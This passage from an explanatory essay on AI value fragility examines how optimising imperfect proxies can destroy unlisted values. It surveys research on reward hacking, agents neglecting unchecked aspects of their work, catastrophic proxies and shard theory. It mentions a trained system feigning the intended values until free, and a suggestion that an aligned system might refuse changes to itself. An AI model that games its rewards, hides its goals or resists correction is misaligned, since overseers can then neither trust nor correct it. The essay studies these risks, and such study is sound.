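Whether Actual Balance holds also depends on how much the system can produce. Suppose a very capable system raises the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 100. Maximising happiness alone now leads to a total of about 6.63, so even the world that started at 3 and 3, with a total of 6, gains instead of losing. But the best feasible state is now worth 11.29, so the shortfall from the best has grown from 2.40 to 4.66. If value were the product of happiness and beauty instead, a world without beauty would be worth nothing whatever the limit, and Actual Balance would always hold. So whether abundance can make up for an omission depends on whether the omitted value is critical.

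### What can be left out safely?

Designers can't list every value, so it would help to know which omissions are harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving where one scores higher on the proxy but has lower true value. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never reduce true value.

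In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner cares equally about all three. If the instruction mentions only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on those two rooms cleans at least as many rooms in total. If the instruction mentions only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both of the other rooms. As a rule of thumb, an omission is safe if the omitted things *together* matter no more than any single thing on the list.

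This rule is hard for a city to meet. Old buildings alone may matter less than either health or income. But the rule applies to the sum of everything the council forgot, and that sum is likely to be larger the more things people care about. So if human values are complex, a short list will almost always fail.

A safe omission in this sense also protects only the owner's total satisfaction. If the robot has time for two rooms, it cleans the attic and the bedroom and never the kitchen, which its objective omits. The owner's total satisfaction is still as high as it could be, because no other pair of rooms would be better.

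Even the safe case depends on the robot making definite choices. Suppose it can also act at random. One plan cleans the attic for certain and nothing else. Another cleans the attic with a probability of 90% and the kitchen for certain. The proxy scores the first plan higher, by 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, once every randomised way of behaving is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as true value does, or if one of the two ranks all behaviour equally. The same holds if only nearly optimal behaviour, or behaviour with only a little randomness, is considered. If the system has only a finite number of possible behaviours, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from true value without ranking them all equally, though it may not be useful.

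Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable relative to people's broader values. Under their definition, a single pair of behaviours ranked the wrong way round is enough to make a proxy hackable. For example, a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing objective and very well on human values. The two rankings conflict, but this is no reason to worry about dishwashing robots. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

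In both models so far, the system has no concern for what the objective omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that partly shares its designer's aims. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The AI agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and its evaluators check only some of them. The agent gives each unchecked aspect a fraction of the weight the designer would, while the checked aspects also earn it a reward from the evaluators.

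The agent never puts more effort into an unchecked aspect than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. If the marginal return on effort grows without limit as effort approaches zero (an Inada condition), the agent gives every aspect some effort. Otherwise it may drop an unchecked aspect entirely. For example, if nobody checks whether an agent's reports are accurate, the agent might still do a quick check that catches a glaring mistake, but skip the slow work of tracing every figure to its source.

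Wang and Huang also argue that the unchecked share of quality grows as agents get more tools. Tools can interact, so each pair may add a new way to fail. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If evaluation resources grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the checked share falls towards zero. This assumes that checking each aspect of quality takes separate resources, so a general evaluator that could judge many aspects at once would weaken the conclusion.

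### Values that survive because they are useful

An unlisted value is most likely to survive when a listed one depends on it. A council might ask for health and income without mentioning clean air, but dirty air makes workers sick, which reduces both. A system that accounted for this would keep the air clean even though its objective leaves it out. The first theorem doesn't apply here, because giving up some clean air no longer allows more of the listed values.

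An invented example shows how a system can preserve clean air even though nobody listed it as a value. The system maximises a city's output, which is the square root of the product of factories and clean air. It has a budget of 10, and each unit of factories or clean air costs 1. Its best choice is 5 units of each, which gives an output of 5. Buying 8 units of factories and 2 of clean air would reduce output to 4, and buying no clean air would reduce it to zero.

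Now suppose an engineer invents filters that do the same job for the factories as clean air, at half the price. The table shows the highest output the system can reach for each amount of clean air it keeps.

| Clean air kept | Output without filters | Output with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.30 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |

The system now spends 5 on factories, 5 on filters and nothing on clean air. Every unit of clean air reduces the maximum output, so the theorem applies again and clean air falls to its minimum. The system would give up all the clean air even if filters cost only 1% less than clean air, but would give up none if they cost 1% more. Keeping the original 5 units would still have allowed slightly more output than before the invention, but the system chooses whichever allocation produces the most.

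The filters can leave people worse off. Suppose that true value is output plus clean air. Before the filters were invented, the system delivered 5 of each, for a total of 10. Afterwards it delivers 7.07 of output and no clean air. The best feasible total is about 12.07 whether or not filters exist, and it includes 8.54 of clean air and uses no filters, so the residents would have no reason to use them. Clean air was not fully protected even before the filters, because the system kept only as much as production needed and the residents wanted considerably more.

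Cities kept many horses while they were the cheapest way to pull a cart, and far fewer once motor vehicles did the work for less. Similarly, meaningful work in the council's city might survive for as long as incomes depend on people having jobs. If the system found a cheaper way to provide the same incomes, the work could disappear without setting back either listed goal.

This protection tends to weaken as systems become more capable, because a better optimiser will find more substitutes. Some useful things may still be irreplaceable. Clean air does much more than keep factory workers productive, and a substitute would have to replace all of its effects on health or income. If crops needed one unit of clean air that no filter could replace, and the city could produce nothing without crops, that unit would survive. A careful system might also keep more clean air than it needed in case the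 filters failed, but only to protect output.

Nothing can substitute for an unlisted value that is *part* of a listed one, rather than a means to it. If the council had asked for a good social life, a drug that only prevented the ill effects of loneliness could not replace friendship, because having friends is part of a good social life. The instruction would then already imply friendship, provided the system's proxy captured what the words mean. If the system measured a good social life by how seldom residents report feeling lonely, the drug would satisfy that measure as well as friendship would.

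## If every value is included but slightly wrong, is that enough?

The theorem about omitted values applies only to a system that omits at least one, and a system that learned its values from examples might not omit any. Most of Yudkowsky's examples involve a mind that lacks one value completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that machine learning makes this kind of mistake.

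Grace points out that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to produce faces from large numbers of photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and an adult writing down human values might forget boredom. Grace guesses that in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his essay, the plan looked more like writing values down, and that people kept his conclusion after deep learning changed the method.

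Grace thinks the important errors are small ones, and that we learn little about them by setting a value to zero. She calls the distance between the values a system learns and human values *d*, and argues that *d* need not be zero. People would probably still disagree with one another after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. So human values form a region rather than a point, and a future run by a system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by another person. Carlsmith worries that these differences between people might be dangerous, whereas Grace takes them as a sign that some error is tolerable. People also learn their values partly from examples, so a trained system's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would shrink those errors.

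Grace mentions two things that increase *d*. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the fit is never perfect. Training might also accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own, in which case *d* could be any size. She finds it plausible that *d* is very small if developers avoid the second problem. She asks what values could be close enough to human values for training to produce them and yet be an absolute disaster, and whether the difference would be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little more concern for satisfaction than for joy.

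### The most face-like face

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he would be impressed once the most face-like image possible looked human. The programs Grace had in mind have two parts, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is a real photograph. People normally use only the generator, which produces typical faces. Soares was apparently thinking of a search for the image that scores highest as a face, and such searches tend to find distorted images that score well.

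One researcher answered that the generator has its own most likely face, which it produces when given the midpoint of its random inputs, and that this face looks like an ordinary person. Others added that image generators don't work by maximising a face score, so improving them does not lead to the failure Soares described.

But the most likely example of something is rarely the best one. Somebody who wants an excellent essay needs to recognise which of many unusual essays is good. Similarly, a system meant to run a city better than anyone has before must score cities that nobody has seen and then act on the highest score. A small error in the score therefore matters more than it would for a program that only imitates existing cities.

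The exchange doesn't refute Grace's point about noses, since learned models do seem to capture the main parts of complicated things. It also doesn't settle whether a learned score stays accurate when a powerful search looks for whatever scores highest. Developers could choose not to run such a search on the score. One participant noted that people don't most want to befriend whatever most strongly triggers their sense of a potential friend. However, avoiding the search may mean accepting lower-scoring plans. Another participant reported that when planning systems rely more heavily on a learned score, their plans score higher but become less realistic.

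Several participants objected that a capable system would understand human values anyway, as it would understand chemistry, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about them. If they are right, the faces are reassuring only if training makes the system pursue the model of value it has learned.

### Accurate everywhere

Suppose that it does. By the bound that Turner mentions, a proxy that is within *ε* of true value *everywhere* loses at most 2*ε* under any amount of optimisation. Writing the bound slightly differently makes it clearer which errors matter. Let *f* be true value and *g* the proxy, let *x* be the truly best state, and let *y* be the state with the highest proxy score. The loss from choosing *y* is

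$$f(x)-f(y)=\underbrace{[f(x)-g(x)]}_{\text{underrating the best}}+\underbrace{[g(x)-g(y)]}_{\text{never positive}}+\underbrace{[g(y)-f(y)]}_{\text{overrating the choice}}$$

Only the errors at *x* and *y* appear in the formula. The proxy can be badly wrong about any number of other states, as long as it doesn't overrate one of them enough to rank it first. But nobody knows in advance which state will rank first, and a search for high scores tends to find states that the proxy overrates. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay concluded that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation.

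The bound also protects only total value. Suppose a city has 100 hectares to divide between woodland and playing fields. Residents value a hectare of woodland at 1.01 and a hectare of playing fields at 1, so the best plan is all woodland, worth 101. A system that swaps these two values never misjudges a plan by more than 1, but it turns all the land into playing fields, worth 100. The residents lose only about 1% of the total value, but they lose all the woodland. So even a proxy that passes the strictest test of accuracy does not guarantee that any particular value survives.

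### One mistake among many states

Developers cannot compare a proxy with human judgement in every possible state, so Cross and colleagues ask what could go wrong if training guaranteed something weaker, such as agreement in most states. They define an *optimiser* as any rule under which more optimisation power never lowers the expected proxy score and unlimited power concentrates probability on the highest scores. The exponential rule in the first section is one example. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation power drives expected human value to its minimum for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. In a milder version, a proxy is *η-catastrophic* if expected human value ends up at or below some number *η*.

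In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, written |*X*|. People and the agent both rate each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training ensures that they disagree on at most a share *β* of the states. If people do not rate every state the same, and consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{|X|}$$

A single mistake is therefore enough, as in a proxy that matches the human ratings except for a rating of 1 for the worst state. Any stricter guarantee would allow no mistakes, so only the human ratings themselves would satisfy it.

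The railway junction from the first section has four settings, so a guarantee that allows 25% disagreement allows a mistake on one of them. The agent that rates a collision above everything else makes only one mistake, so it meets the guarantee. The table compares it with an invented agent that also makes one mistake.

| Setting | People | Catastrophic agent | Harmless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
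| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both turn and collide | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A test that counted mistakes would give both agents the same score, although one always sends the trains straight and the other always crashes them. Cross and colleagues note that the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and one with 30 has more than a billion. The error rate needed to rule out a catastrophic agent therefore soon becomes too small for anyone to verify.

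The more states people rate as perfect, the more mistakes a proxy needs to be catastrophic. Suppose people use at least three different ratings and rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must underrate every perfect state, because any that it rated correctly would be among its top-rated states and an optimiser might settle there. It must also overrate the worst state, so it needs one more mistake than there are perfect states. If 1,000 states out of a million are perfect, that takes 1,001 mistakes.

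This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people at the railway considered it perfect to send both trains straight, and the agent agreed but also rated a collision 1.0. Under the exponential rule, with all four settings equally likely at the start, the trains would end up colliding half the time. The agent falls outside the definition only because some other optimiser would always send the trains straight. The protection also depends on the scale having a ceiling, because if an agent could rate a collision 2.0, one mistake would again be enough.

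### A thin spike

The second model drops the finite list of states. A state is now a point with *n* coordinates, each between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy are both continuous, meaning that they have no sudden jumps, and both reach 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. Developers sample states and allow small disagreements. Their guarantee is

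$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)|>\alpha\,\big]<\beta$$

so the proxy differs from true value by more than a tolerance *α* with a probability below *β*. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every true value function and every positive *α* and *β*, however small.

Their proof builds such a proxy by starting with the true value function and trimming its highest and lowest ratings by less than the tolerance. No state is now rated 1, so they add a narrow spike up to 1 at the worst state. They also add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else so that the proxy still uses the full scale. The spike and the dip can be as thin as the test requires. The top of the spike is the proxy's single highest point, so enough optimisation pressure will always push the world to the worst state.

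In a made-up example, the world has one coordinate, and its true value equals that coordinate, so 0 is the worst state and 1 is the best. The tests sample states evenly and require the proxy to differ from the true value by more than 0.05 in fewer than one case in a thousand. A proxy can pass if it limits ratings to between 0.025 and 0.975, with a spike of width 0.0003 at the worst state and a dip extending 0.0003 to each side of the middle. A thousand random tests would miss the spike about three times in four. The table shows what happens when a system optimises this proxy using the exponential rule, starting with all states equally likely.

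| Optimisation pressure *k* | Chance of being in the spike | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 300 | 6% | 0.93 |
| 400 | 38% | 0.61 |
| 500 | 86% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Up to a pressure of about 100, the system seems excellent, and each increase in power makes the world better. Its record up to then contains no sign of the spike.

In a world with many dimensions, the bad region can be fairly wide, so the spike is less contrived than it looks in one dimension. A region covering a tenth of the range of each of ten coordinates fills only one ten-billionth of the space, and describing a city takes far more than ten coordinates. A proxy could therefore assign wrong scores to a whole family of unfamiliar cities without random tests ever including one of them.

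Choosing the tests deliberately gives only limited protection. The theorem assumes that the tests are spread across the world. If the world had a single worst state and developers tested only that state, every proxy that passed would rate it correctly, so none would be totally catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that proxies that passed could still bring human value arbitrarily close to the minimum. A proxy could do this by overrating a state right next to the worst one.

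These results are consistent with the 2*ε* bound because *ε* is the proxy's largest error anywhere, and the tests limit only how often the proxy is far off. In the one-dimensional example, the proxy differs from true value by about 0.001 on average but by 1, the entire scale, at the tip of the spike. So *ε* is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 2.

Testing a sample of states can bound the error everywhere if neither function changes too quickly. Suppose that moving a distance of 1 changes each function by at most *L*, and that every state is within a distance *h* of a tested state where the functions differ by at most *α*. Then they differ by at most *α* + 2*Lh* everywhere. Limiting how quickly the functions change would rule out the thin spike, which is more than 3,000 times as steep as true value in the example. But this method requires tests near every possible state.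 With tests spaced a tenth apart, one coordinate needs about ten tests and ten coordinates need about ten billion. True value may also change quickly in places, since moving one train by a few metres can turn a near miss into a collision.

### Every value at the wrong price

In Cross and colleagues' third model, the agent has a tradeoff proxy, which increases with every attribute people care about and can be wrong only about the exchange rates between them. This would seem to solve the problem of missing values.

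Such an agent moves towards the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. But the frontier can contain very bad states. For a bounded feasible set, Cross and colleagues prove that an *η*-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value of *η* or less. A tradeoff proxy can therefore be as bad as the worst point on the frontier, but no worse. To prove this, they pick a point on the frontier, draw a surface through it that touches the feasible set nowhere else, and build a proxy that rates all states on that surface equally. The surface may need to bend sharply, but the proxy still rises with every attribute and gives the chosen point the highest score of any feasible state.

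In the restaurant example, the frontier runs from a few excellent meals made with expensive ingredients to as many meals as the budget allows, with no customer satisfaction at all. That second extreme is on the frontier because any improvement in the food would mean fewer meals. An agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may therefore serve terrible food. It will still serve some food, because closing the kitchen is not on the frontier: the agent could serve some meals without giving anything up.

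How bad the worst frontier point is depends on how the values combine. The restaurant is mediocre if an unpleasant meal still has some value because it feeds somebody. But if satisfaction is critical, meaning that losing it makes the rest worthless, serving a thousand unpleasant meals may be no better than serving none.

The theorem allows any exchange rate, however absurd, so it doesn't show that *slightly* wrong rates are dangerous. In Neth's example, where the best feasible state has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, a proxy that weighted happiness at 60% and beauty at 40% would lead to 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty. True value would drop by less than 1%, from 6.64 to 6.58, and beauty by about a tenth. The frontier in that example is curved, so each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. In the woodland example, the frontier is straight, so giving up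 a hectare of one kind always adds a hectare of the other, and a much smaller error eliminated one of the two values. Designers who think they have the weights roughly right would therefore also need to know the shape of the frontier.

Total catastrophe is harder to produce this way. It requires a state on the frontier that is also the worst of all feasible states, so every other feasible state must have more of some attribute and less of another. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted diamond with two such corners, but consider such shapes unnatural. They consider the opposite case, where no tradeoff proxy is even partly catastrophic, equally unnatural. This would happen, for example, if one state had the most of everything and was therefore best under every tradeoff proxy.

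### Does training produce such proxies?

The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that the theorems do not show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and they would expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if developers enforced strict agreement with human ratings. So this proxy only partly answers Grace's question. It closely matches human values almost everywhere and still leads to disaster, but she asked for a value function that a system would plausibly have after a lot of training.

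Estimating the probability requires a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. The railway example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Suppose an agent copies the human ratings except for one setting, picked at random, whose rating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After strong optimisation, there is a 75% chance that the trains still go straight, a 22.5% chance that one of them turns, and a 2.5% chance that they collide. But an agent is more likely to be wrong about events missing from its training data, and the data may contain no collisions. If the wrong rating is always the one for the collision, the chance of a collision rises to 10%.

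In a larger world, an agent has more options to misjudge. Suppose the agent at the junction with 20 switches rates 99.9% of the settings correctly and gives the rest random ratings. If the best setting has a true rating of 0.9, about 105 of the roughly 1,050 mistaken ratings will be higher than that. The agent is then almost certain to choose a setting it has misjudged. If its mistakes are unrelated to true value, its choice will on average be no better than a setting picked at random. That is not catastrophic by the formal definition, but at a junction where most settings cause collisions, the agent's choice would probably cause one.

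Learned errors probably aren't scattered like this. A neural network that has learned what collisions look like should recognise many collisions it has never seen, and its mistakes should tend to cluster. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that trained models tend to learn simple functions, and suggest modelling the distribution as a *simplicity prior*, in which each extra bit in the shortest program that computes a function roughly halves that function's probability.

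But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose a rule giving the worst state the top rating adds 20 bits to the program for true value. The resulting proxy is about a million times less probable than true value. In a language with a one-bit command for that rule, the proxy would be half as probable as true value. Cross and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate would need a stronger assumption about which language a training process in effect uses. Simplicity might also favour the wrong functions, because if the true value function is as long as the complexity claim implies, shorter functions may fit the training data just as well.

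The term "slight error" is also ambiguous. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a project page from Cross and colleagues' research group, Dovetail, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct value function. This changes the description by about one bit but produces the worst possible outcome. The reversed function is wrong about almost every state, so a handful of tests would reveal the error, whereas nearly all tests would miss the spike. Still, according to the same page, small changes usually have small effects. For instance, if value is shaped like a smooth hill with a single peak, moving the hill slightly moves the peak slightly.

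Dovetail also says on its page that it believes a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values AI systems would actually end up with would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimisation. It believes another non-trivial fraction would turn out well, but nobody has derived either fraction.

The amount of optimisation matters as much as the distribution of proxies, because the theorems describe what happens as optimisation pressure grows without limit. In the spike example, the proxy is catastrophic by definition, yet a system that stopped at a pressure of 100 would leave the world nearly perfect. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend studying designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

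## Would a system with many different values protect ones nobody listed?

The catastrophic proxies that Cross and colleagues constructed do their damage through a single scoring function. A trained system may have nothing of the kind. It may instead have thousands of separate tendencies, some towards keeping people healthy and others towards politeness or tidy code, which all influence its decisions. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in an online exchange in 2022 that such a system would be less likely to miss something important than one with a few fixed goals. His argument runs roughly like this:

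1. What a system computes depends on its inputs, and "values" is a label for certain parts of that computation.
2. A system that meets many kinds of situation therefore runs many kinds of computation, and its values vary with the situation.
3. People can bring only a few values to mind at once. Any list of human values is a small sample from a continuous spread, and people draw that sample in one particular situation.
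4. A small sample misses most of the spread, so human values seem fragile to anyone who inspects them by making a list.
5. A system with a *broad distribution of values* (many different values, each with some influence on what it does) is likelier to give some weight to things nobody knew to include. Its behaviour is something like a negotiated agreement among those values.

Pope calls the mistake in step 4 a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of object where another belongs. Here, people judge the whole spread of values by what happens to a list of values.

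Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he also thought that short lists of values would fail. The disagreement is over step 5, which the earlier steps don't establish. They describe how human values are spread out, but step 5 requires the *system's* values to be spread over much the same things. A system could have ten thousand values, none of them related to friendship. Another participant in a related discussion thought it would be easy to get as much diversity as people want, but hard to get the right kinds. On this view, most complicated goals would fill the world with complicated patterns that people would find worthless.

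The point about small samples also applies to the system's training situations, which don't include a city that a superhuman system has been running for thirty years.

### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* to explain where so many values would come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates it with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the reward centre in their brain activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, in a step called credit assignment. After enough repetitions, the person develops a shard, a lasting tendency to seek out friends, which becomes active in suitable circumstances.

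On this view, a person's values are the shards that reward has built up over a lifetime, and none of them needs to be a desire for reward itself. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to artificial systems that learn by reinforcement, and describes the programme's aim as explaining how a system's rewards relate to the values it ends up with. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, contrasted ruthless, coherent optimisation with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

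Some shards may be capable enough to bargain with one another. The LessWrong forum's entry on shard theory suggests that such bargaining might explain why people act against their own better judgement. One supporter of Pope's view imagined a version of himself who grew up finding scuttling spiders rewarding instead of small fluffy animals. He thought the two of them would get along, perhaps by agreeing to keep rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

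If human values are a bargain among many fairly simple parts, they could be complex without being fragile. Changing the strength of one part would shift the bargain only a little, whereas dialling one wrong digit of MIRI's phone number means not reaching MIRI at all. But the spider example is an easy test, because neither person wants anything that harms the other, and they divide the galaxy instead of competing for all of it. Fragility, as Carlsmith uses the term, concerns *extreme* optimisation, and we can learn little about that from an amicable division of territory.

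Critics within the field thought the theory lacked substance. One called it a reframing of the usual assumption in machine learning that a neural network is a set of rules of thumb. The same critic said that its supporters were so intent on rebutting the idea of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. One of the theory's developers later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

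Whether a system made of shards protects unlisted values depends heavily on how the shards combine into an agent. Suppose they settle into a stable bargain in which no value could be better satisfied without another being satisfied less. If the set of feasible outcomes is also convex, the system acts as though it were maximising a single scoring function, a weighted sum of its values. If that sum includes everything people care about, it is a tradeoff proxy and can still go badly wrong. If it leaves out a value such as quiet, and quiet competes with the others for resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies. Having many values therefore avoids the theorem's result only if those values include quiet, or if the system never becomes coherent enough for the theorem to apply.

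### Three conditions for preserving anything

The exchange turned to rainforests, which people cut down even though many care about forests. Pope replied that a system must meet three conditions to preserve any particular thing: some of its values must favour preserving it, those values must persist over time, and they must have enough influence to ensure that it is preserved. A system with broader values would meet the first condition for more things. Pope thought the prospects for all three were "pretty good", though he said he wasn't ready to write up his full case.

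The three conditions are useful because a value can fail any of them separately. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding for the city's old buildings, the chance that all three hold would be only about 50%.

Even the first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a system may value something close to what people care about without valuing the thing itself. Pope's main critic in the exchange pointed out that some people protect forests today because they care about the animals, and others because they enjoy the scenery. With advanced enough technology, it might be more efficient to clear the forest for computers, then simulate happy animals for one group and beautiful scenery for the other. Details that neither group cared about, such as the insides of the plants, would disappear. A system might similarly value the *look* of an old town, and satisfy that value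 with new façades.

Pope argued that values tend to persist because of how they form. A person has brain circuits for recognising and thinking about dogs because the person has met dogs. Those circuits are guaranteed continued use only if the world still contains dogs, so they would incline the person against a future without dogs, even one that replaced them with something "more optimal". He thought this might explain why people want to keep so much of the present world, which most simple utility functions would not favour, and why people come to value more things as they encounter them. A system that learned in a similar way would tend to protect the world it knew. He also expected an aligned system of slightly superhuman ability to refuse changes to itself unless it was confident that its values would survive, much as most people would refuse a pill that would turn them into murderers.

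Recordings or simulations of dogs might activate these circuits as much as actual dogs do, so the system might not preserve actual dogs. The argument also covers only things the system already processes, so it doesn't apply to a value that no training situation involved. And if the argument holds, it protects every value in the system, including those that people would want to remove.

Pope concedes that a system could still end up pursuing a "dumb" goal such as paperclips if its values were so heavily concentrated on things close to paperclips that those values could always override the rest. He gives this as another reason for wanting a broad distribution. It also means that the number of values reveals little about how safe they are. Suppose a system has a thousand values, and one closely related cluster holds 60% of the influence. "A negotiated agreement" among them could mean settling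 every decision by majority vote, in which case the cluster would always win and the other values would have no effect. It could also mean dividing resources in proportion to influence, in which case the other values would control 40% of them.

Shard theory adds another difficulty, because shards are active only in certain contexts. Even a strong value won't influence an important decision if it is inactive at the time. For example, a system might strongly tend to protect quiet when a resident complains about noise, but not when it plans a road network from a spreadsheet.

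### Breadth also lets in values people would reject

Pope's critic doubted that more diversity meant more safety, because some of the new values might be bad by human standards. The critic gave the example of a system that maximises smiles. Forcing someone to smile might make that person unhappy, but the system would give no weight to that unhappiness. A future with both people and smile maximisers would still be more diverse than one with people alone.

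Pope answered that a smile maximiser is a very narrow system. He had in mind a single system with many values, including maximising smiles. It would probably also give some weight to making people actually happy, and it could satisfy both values by making people smile *because* they were happy.

The critic agreed that breadth makes a complete omission less likely, but objected that "you're more likely to accidentally incorporate something you actively don't want". Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it makes them happy. The AI might develop one value for smiles, another for button presses, another for dopamine in the person's brain, and a dozen or a thousand more. The critic found it plausible that an AI with these values would spend some fraction of the universe's resources in ways the person would approve of. But most of the resources might go to copies of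 that person with a hand wired to press the button ten times a second, a face frozen in a grin, and a drug that raises serotonin. Serotonin accompanied happiness in training, but at an extreme it might feel like an unpleasant form of manic insanity.

A simple calculation shows what breadth can change. Let *p* be the share of all the values that a system might plausibly learn that favour quiet, and suppose the system learns *n* values, each drawn independently. Then

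$$\Pr(\text{at least one value favours quiet})=1-(1-p)^n$$

The table takes *p* to be 1% and gives every learned value equal influence.

| Number of values | Chance that at least one favours quiet | Average influence of quiet, if included | Average influence of quiet overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 1% |

A system with many different values is nearly certain to give an unlisted value such as quiet a small influence, while a system with few values has a small chance of giving it a large one. Quiet's expected influence is no greater in the broader system, but that system is better if the first bit of quiet matters more than further increases.

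The same table applies to anything harmful that 1% of the possible values favour. A system with ten values will probably not value manic copies of people, but one with a thousand almost certainly will, at least a little. If the harm is proportional to the resources spent on it, the expected harm is the same in both cases. But if even a little of it ruins the future, a broad system is much riskier than a narrow one. Whether breadth helps overall therefore depends on whether there are more critical goods, which must be present, or critical evils, which must be absent. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss moral views on which one bad star system among a vast number spoils everything, which suggests that critical evils deserve at least as much attention as critical goods.

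Pope's hope that values would cooperate also fails if one value can be satisfied separately with few enough resources. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources and two equally influential values, one for happy people and one for smiles. Making a person happy takes 10 units and also produces a smile. If making a copy with a frozen grin takes 12 units, the two sides do best by pooling everything to make 10 happy, smiling people. If they split the resources equally instead, the happiness side would make 5 happy, smiling people and the smile side could make about 4 grinning copies, for a total of about 9 smiles.

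If making a grinning copy now takes only 1 unit, the smile side can make 50 of them with its own half, bringing the total to 55 smiles. It would gain nothing by pooling resources for 10. The smile side supported real happiness only while that was the way to produce a smile that took the fewest units. Clean air was in the same position before anyone invented the filters.

If a manic copy is as bad as a happy person is good, the divided system scores 5 − 50 = −45. That is better than a pure smile maximiser, which would make 100 manic copies and score −100, but much worse than a paperclip maximiser, which would make no happy people or manic copies and score 0. On these numbers, giving a system some concern for human happiness doesn't make up for also giving it a distorted version of that concern.

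A third value could change this. If the system also has an aversion to distress, with the same influence as the others, each value controls a third of the resources. If 1 unit of resources is enough to make one grinning copy feel nothing, the result is about 3 happy people and 33 copies that no longer suffer, for a total of about 3. So a system with many values can learn some that counteract its bad ones, as well as the bad ones themselves. But here a third of the resources goes to ending suffering created with another third, and the outcome depends on the system happening to have learned the right aversion.

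### A thousand values from one signal

The table above assumes that each value is drawn independently, but values that come from one training process share its blind spots. Pope expects learned values to reflect the computations that earned high reward on "various shallow proxies" of the training objective. Smiles, button presses and dopamine are different proxies of this kind, but they all became values because one person pressed one button.

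If nothing in training ever made a reward depend on quiet, *p* is zero, and a million values would cover it no better than ten. More generally, let *c* be the chance that the whole training process was blind to quiet. The chance of coverage is then

$$(1-c)\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]$$

With *c* at 40% and *p* at 1%, a system with a hundred values has a 38% chance of including quiet, and one with a thousand has a 60% chance. Adding more values cannot raise the chance above 60%. Similarly, averaging a thousand readings from a badly calibrated thermometer reduces the random errors but not the calibration error.

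The training signal may teach a system to act against a value, not just overlook it. Residents might reward faster journeys so consistently that many of the system's values come to favour busy roads at the expense of quiet. A larger number of values would then make the system sacrifice quiet more reliably.

Pope thinks that rewarding an AI for helping people during training may be enough to make it want to help them. A related argument is that people develop a taste for ice cream only after eating some and finding it rewarding, so an AI that is never rewarded for a bad action should never learn to seek that action out. A sceptic asked whether this amounted to saying "use the true reward function".

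The sceptic's question is especially hard to answer for unlisted values. If a system learns to seek only what it was rewarded for, then without the right rewards it will seek neither ice cream nor quiet. Developers who know that quiet matters can check whether training rewards it. They can't check for a value nobody has thought of, so the system could learn it only as a side effect of rewards for other things.

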